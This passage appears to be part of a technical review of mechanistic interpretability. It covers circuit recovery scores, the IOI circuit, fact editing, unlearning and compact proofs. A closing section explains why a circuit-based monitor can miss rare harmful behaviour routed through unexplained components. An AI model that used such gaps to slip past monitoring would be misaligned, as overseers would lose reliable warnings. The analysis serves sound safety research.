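Recovery and inverse are the keep and remove fractions, applied to places in the text instead of components. A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75, inverse was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero MLP weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Single weights are therefore poor units for dense models. Even in the sparse models, most weights failed the test, and the rule for a weight that passes describes when the weight matters but not what it does.

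Korznikov and colleagues show that a computation can be concentrated in one network and distributed in another that does nearly the same thing. They trained a dense MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse blocks with 8,192. For a typical sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the associated activity, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. A researcher who studied only the dense block would see distributed computation and might not realize that a simpler description existed. An ordinary language model may not have a sparse description, whereas this dense block had to have one because it learned from a sparse block.

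Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model more directly. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP block. Training also included forward passes that switch from one model to the other partway through, and required them to match the dense model's predictions. The two models therefore have to agree at every layer, and any difference in mechanism must lie within a single block.

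To test the bridges, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, where the model has to choose between a colon and a new line. These results show that the dense model has a corresponding direction that can change its answer, but not that it computes the signal through the same few connections or that it has no other route to the answer. The same doubt applies to Senthil Kumar's condensed circuits.

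A better argument for learning from sparse models is that their circuits suggest experiments on dense ones. The best example so far is the mistake on long lists. Gao and colleagues inferred it from a sparse circuit, and dense models of similar ability turned out to make it too. The dense models may share the sparse model's mechanism, but they could also lose track of brackets in a long list for some other reason. To find out, researchers would have to look for the averaging step in a dense model and intervene on it.

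## What can be concluded from a partial circuit

Even when a circuit recovers most of a behaviour, it may not be how the model produces that behaviour. Researchers often conclude that it is, but this conclusion depends on four premises, and a high recovery score does not establish any of them.

| Premise | Test that bears on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures the mechanism | Repeat the measurement with other metrics and replacement values, and look at single prompts | The circuit omits both helpful and harmful components, and the omissions cancel |
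| The rest of the model is unimportant | Ablate the circuit and run the rest, then remove the same components from both circuit and model | Other components can do the same job |
| No other circuit would do as well | Search again with the circuit's edges excluded | The search returned one of several good circuits |
| The result holds on new inputs | Compare the circuit with the model on other versions of the task | The model handles other prompts differently |

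The IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference but does not pass all of these tests. A greedy search found sets of heads that, when removed from both the circuit and the model, make the two disagree almost completely. The circuit also outperforms the model on prompts that repeat both names.

An explanation of how a model does something usually assigns each component a role, but that role may fit only some of the time. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Pythia 160M that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head in work on IOI. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 general-text examples. It may behave more regularly on IOI sentences, but an AI agent that analysed it for that task did not consistently find the pattern either.

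### Five explanations for the missing share

Suppose a circuit recovers 87% of the score. The other 13% could have any of five explanations, or several at once.

| Explanation | Observation that favours it |
|---|---|
| Missing components | Adding a few particular components closes most of the gap |
| Redundancy | The model keeps much of its score without the circuit, so keep + remove is well above 1 |
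| Many small contributions | Each added component closes a little of the gap, and keep + remove is about 1 |
| Mixed prompts | The circuit scores well on one group of prompts and badly on another |
| Artefact of the ablation | The gap changes when researchers use other replacement values |

When components are redundant, a partial circuit that includes only one of them often scores as well as the full model, because one working copy is enough. It scores lower when each copy is only partly sufficient, for example when either of two components scores 0.7 alone and the pair scores 1.

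Missing components and many small contributions can be the same thing. If a circuit leaves 13% of the score unexplained, 20 components outside it that each add 0.65% would account for the gap, and a search with a 1% threshold would miss them all. Whether to describe this as 20 missing components or as distributed computation depends on what size of contribution counts as small.

Averages cannot always separate small contributions from mixed prompts, but scores for single prompts can.

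The effects of mixed prompts can be harder to distinguish from artefacts of the ablation. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a search for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the model. For each circuit, the researchers used resample ablation on all one million pairings of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts. On IOI, the KL divergence between circuit and model averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones.

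In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" although the clean prompt did not contain it. The researchers again suspect that components outside the circuit play a strong role on certain inputs. But the ablation copied information about "file" into the run, so the error may not reflect anything the model does on the clean prompt. The IOI result is less open to this objection. The romantic pattern was even clearer in earlier runs that used one fixed corrupted prompt, so differences between corrupted prompts cannot explain it, though a mismatch between the romantic object and the fixed prompt still might.

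### Predicting errors on new prompts

A partial circuit is useful if it helps researchers predict what the model will do. Wang and colleagues used their account of IOI to design prompts that should confuse GPT-2 small. According to that account, the model rules out the name that occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day". In a control set, the added sentence repeated the wrong name.

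| Extra sentence | Logit difference | Prompts on which the model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Repeats the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Repeats the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra length did not cause the errors. The prediction succeeded, but Wang and colleagues add that, because the prompts are simple, someone could have found them without the circuit with enough effort. They also did not fully understand how the model handles these prompts.

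The account predicted that errors would rise, but not by how much. If the model followed the three-step algorithm exactly, it would drop both names and have no answer left, yet it still preferred the right name on over three quarters of the prompts. Running the circuit alone would have predicted the model's difficulty less well than this account did, because the circuit's score falls much less than the model's on similar prompts, as Nainani and colleagues found.

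### Editing facts

If researchers know which components store a fact, they might expect to know where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Add noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle".
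2. Restore the clean outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers.
3. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. An edit's success was almost unrelated to the tracing effect at that layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

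A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

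One possible explanation is that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so. An edit to one layer can then override what the others supply. On this view, tracing may correctly show where the intact model carries the information without showing where an edit works best.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that researchers have found where a model produces a behavior. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They selected the 16 of 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference looked like good evidence that the selected heads played a special role in truthfulness.

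Wang and Veitch then trained the edits to be as effective as possible. After this training, edits at 16 random heads often worked as well as edits at the selected heads, and about as well as training the output weights of all the heads. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own. Trained edits at many places in the model can evidently produce truthful answers, so a successful edit at one place does not show that the model normally relies on it. The experiment covers one model and one behaviour.

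Choosing where to edit a model seems to help if researchers find the right step of the computation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Some MLP layers look up the athlete's sport, and later components extract it for the answer. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question became multiple choice, and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Choosing components by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model.

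Guo and colleagues had expected this, because a method that measures only the output tends to favour the components that extract a fact. If researchers edit those components, the fact is still available to any others that can extract it. So a circuit that recovers nearly all of an answer can still be the wrong place to edit.

In an ordinary model, researchers cannot check whether an edit reached the weights that store a fact, because nobody knows which weights those are. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by training invented people's personal details into chosen weights of two models. They then scored methods for removing the details by how well the changed weights matched the chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best standard method scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses almost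 as well as a simple method that was given the right weights, which scored 0.915. When the researchers retrained the model on other personal data, it leaked the fewest addresses if the simple method had been used, but for numerical details the best standard method prevented leaks equally well.

This shows that knowing where information is stored can make removal more thorough when the storage is local. Boglioni and colleagues trained their models to store memories locally, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not store them so locally. Removal may also depend on how much the representations of unwanted knowledge overlap with those of other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that three removal methods all balanced forgetting and retention better in less entangled models.

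### Turning a circuit into a proof

A guarantee about a model has to cover the parts that nobody has explained. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) studied 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, that had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

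Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across models. A shorter proof can use the explanation to avoid checking most inputs, but only by assuming that the unexplained parts reduce accuracy as much as possible, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right answer 3 logits ahead of every other, and each of ten unexplained components can raise or lower this lead by up to 0.5. In practice their effects may cancel, so that ablating all ten changes nothing and the circuit recovers 100%. But the proof has to allow for all ten lowering the lead at once:

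guaranteed lead = 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2

The proof therefore cannot guarantee the right answer, even though the circuit has a perfect score. The results for the real models show how the guarantee weakens as the proof gets shorter:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's three paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
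| Also use the way attention grows with the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lower figures come from gaps in the proof. Small errors also compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. One of their proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

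The bounds were tighter for models that the simplified explanation fitted more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. This makes a bound useful for comparing explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism. But the method is far from ready for language models, which have MLP blocks, normalisation and many layers in which errors can compound. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of the typical case, which would make the bounds tighter but no longer certain.

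### Rare behaviour and safety claims

Safety researchers are often concerned with behaviour that a model almost never shows. Suppose a circuit fully recovers the model's score on 999 prompts out of 1,000. On the other prompt, the model does something harmful using different components, and the circuit recovers nothing:

average recovery = (999 × 100% + 1 × 0%) / 1,000 = 99.9%

A circuit can match the model almost perfectly on average and still fail to reproduce a rare harmful behaviour. The test prompts may not trigger that behaviour at all. If one input in 1,000 triggers it, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such input, and researchers need about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

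uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many prompts researchers need in order to put a reliable upper limit on a circuit's error. For a limit that covers 99% of prompts, 1,049 are enough for 95% confidence. For a limit that covers 99.9% of prompts, with 99.9% confidence, researchers need 31,236. But even that limit allows any error at all on the remaining 0.1%, which is how often the harmful behaviour occurs in the example. Both figures also assume that later inputs resemble the test prompts, which will not be true if someone is deliberately searching for inputs that cause harm.

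Researchers differ on how useful partial explanations are. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results instead of by how fully they explain a model. They acknowledge that incomplete methods have worked. For example, concepts extracted from a model have helped chess grandmasters play better, and researchers can make a model refuse requests by changing its activations. Boglioni and colleagues also see practical value in partial knowledge of a model. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training, so that developers know where to remove it.

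Others emphasise what such methods can miss. Joshi and colleagues warn that interventions which look effective on benchmarks often fail when the inputs change. Wang and Veitch argue that even if a behaviour can in some sense be located, locating it doesn't provide a way to monitor the model, because changes in unrelated places can alter the same behaviour. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think that using circuits for guarantees or in safety-critical systems requires an account of the model's behaviour on all inputs. They expect the IOI circuit to do even worse on untested prompts, such as one in which Mary secretly plans to give someone an atomic bomb. They concede that the danger is speculative as long as nobody has built a safety measure on such a circuit.

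Much of this disagreement is about what the circuit is supposed to prove. If blocking a route stops the harmful answer on the tested prompts, a partial circuit can show that a harmful route exists, despite the unexplained 13%. But it can't show that the model has no other harmful route, because the unexplained part could contain one. A monitor on the known route can therefore give a useful warning, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the model is safe.

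### What a report should state

Joshi and colleagues want every interpretability claim to specify the quantity measured, the interventions used and the other explanations that fit the same evidence. For a circuit's percentage to be interpretable, a report should state:

- the prompts, how the researchers chose them, and what information the corruption removes
- the type and number of units in the circuit, its share of the model, and any parts outside it that kept running
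- the replacement values, the token positions, and whether the ablation applied to nodes or edges
- the metric, the scores of the circuit, the whole model and the fully ablated model, and whether averaging came before or after division
- the model's score without the circuit, and its score without a matched random set of components
- the spread of scores over single prompts, including the worst cases
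- how much the circuit changes when the researchers repeat the search
- the results on prompts that played no part in the search

The main claim for the IOI circuit could then be that 26 heads at specified positions keep 3.10 of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on prompts from 15 templates. Here, all MLP blocks keep running, and the other heads' outputs are replaced with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names. When certain heads are removed from both the circuit and the model, their logit differences can be as much as 3.09 apart. On prompts that mention both names twice, the circuit scores 29% higher than the model.
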